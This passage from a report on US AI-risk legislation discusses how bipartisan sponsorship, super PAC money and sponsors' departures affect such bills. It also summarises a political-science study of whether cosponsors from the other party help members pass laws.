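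The risk has been limited so far because no sponsor has had to vote on these bills. Research that Laurel Harbridge-Yong and two other political scientists reviewed suggests that members who break with their party in recorded votes are more likely to face a serious primary challenger. Sponsoring a bill that stays in committee is less conspicuous. Overriding a veto would be much harder for Republicans because they would have to vote against Trump on the record.

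Democrats also risk losing support when they compromise. When Trahan agreed to limit state laws, some Democrats and safety advocates turned against her bill. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, still cited her work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

Election money can make sponsors more cautious. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It first announced it would oppose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for the House. At the Pro-Human Assembly, Sanders challenged AI executives to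 stop funding super PACs that target candidates "who are fighting for serious guardrails on AI".

Supporters of regulation have organized too. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded a rival network called Public First and hoped to raise $50 million. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm. The money helps sponsors answer attacks, but it also lets opponents say that one AI company is paying for rules that would burden its competitors.

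Both networks support candidates from both parties, so a sponsor in a safe seat could face a well-funded challenger from the same party. A large budget might also discourage other members from sponsoring a bill, even if no advertisement runs.

Partnerships also end when people leave. Ken Buck left the House in 2024 with the nuclear-launch bill still in committee. Other members had taken up the idea, however, and two years later the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban in its draft defense bill. Romney's departure seems to have hurt his bill more, since nobody appears to have reintroduced it. But Jerry Moran, the other Republican sponsor, stayed in the Senate, so losing a Republican partner cannot be the whole reason. The group may have had nobody else willing to lead.

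A member who is about to leave Congress can sometimes get more done. Rob Portman's bill on global catastrophic risk, for example, became law in December 2022, during his last weeks in the Senate.

### Whether a partner helps a bill

In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, political scientists Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) tested whether support from the other party helps members pass laws. They studied the public bills introduced in the House and Senate from 1973 to 2016, and scored each member in every two-year Congress on how far the member's bills advanced toward becoming law. The average score is 1.

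The researchers then calculated the share of cosponsors from the other party on each of a member's bills and averaged those shares. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, introduced two bills in 2013 and 2014 that attracted cosponsors. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one bill (40%) and two of the three on the other (67%), so his average was about 53%. The researchers used shares because a simple count would mostly reward members who introduced many bills, and because successful bills gain cosponsors as they advance.

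Harbridge-Yong and colleagues compared each member with the same person in other Congresses, so that permanent differences between members would not distort the results. They also accounted for seniority, ideology, leadership posts and election margins. An increase of one standard deviation (about 19 percentage points) in the share of cosponsors from the other party went with a score about 0.08 higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate, or 6 to 8% of the average score of 1. They found no sign that the benefit had shrunk as the parties moved apart.

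The benefit peaked when about half of a member's cosponsors came from the other party. Members with a larger share than that were probably losing support at home. Cosponsoring the other party's bills did not by itself improve a member's score, but members who did so attracted more cosponsors from that party to their own bills.

Other advantages were much larger:

| Change for a member | House score | Senate score |
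|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more support from the other party | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Belonging to the majority party | +0.79 | +0.35 |
| Chairing a subcommittee | +0.68 | +0.31 |
| Chairing a full committee | +2.77 | +1.04 |

In these figures, chairing a House committee is associated with a gain 33 times as large as the gain from attracting more cosponsors from the other party. This suggests that sponsors of AI bills should care more about winning over a committee chair than about adding another cosponsor from the other party. But a single member's score doesn't capture the advantage of having sponsors in both parties when control of a chamber changes. When the Senate changes hands in January 2027, Hawley will leave the majority and Blumenthal will join it, so their bill would still have a sponsor in the majority.

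Dobson (2025) found a similar relationship in a study of 401,720 bills in 43 state legislatures, described in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The Bipartisan Path Revisited* (2025). Members with more support from the other party were generally more effective, but the strength of the link varied from one legislature to another.

None of this proves that the partners cause the bills to succeed. A member might introduce more moderate bills in one Congress than in the next, and moderate bills both attract opponents and pass more easily. The sponsors' technical knowledge and committee seats could also help their bills, regardless of who signs them. Some members also don't want to pass laws. Harbridge-Yong pointed out in Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023) that inaction can suit conservatives who want a smaller government, so a Republican who thinks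 AI needs no new rules has little to gain from a Democratic partner.

The study measures a member's whole record and is much less informative about a single bill. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would score 100%, because its only cosponsor came from the other party. Lieu's 2023 nuclear bill would score 20%, although it had five Republican cosponsors. The study also leaves out independents, so it would not cover King or Sanders.

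There are far too few AI bills to detect an effect of this size. Only a few percent of all bills become law. If ten bills each had a 4% chance of passing, the probability that all would fail would be about 66%. If partners raised each bill's chance by 8%, to 4.3%, it would be about 64%. Every separate bill on extreme AI risk has failed so far, but this is weak evidence that partners don't help.

Markey's version of the nuclear-launch bill had no Republican support in the Senate, while Lieu's nearly identical version had the support of five Republicans in the House. Neither version got out of committee, so the comparison shows only that five Republicans were not enough to advance the bill in the House.

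Three measures became law: Portman and Peters's act on catastrophic risk, the policy on AI and nuclear safeguards, and the Pentagon committee on AGI. All had support from both parties, but so did most of the bills that failed. The three that passed put no duties on AI companies, and each became law as part of the annual defense bill. Either fact could explain their success at least as well as the bipartisan partnerships. The main score in Harbridge-Yong and colleagues' study would leave out all three, because it doesn't count text that becomes law inside another member's bill.
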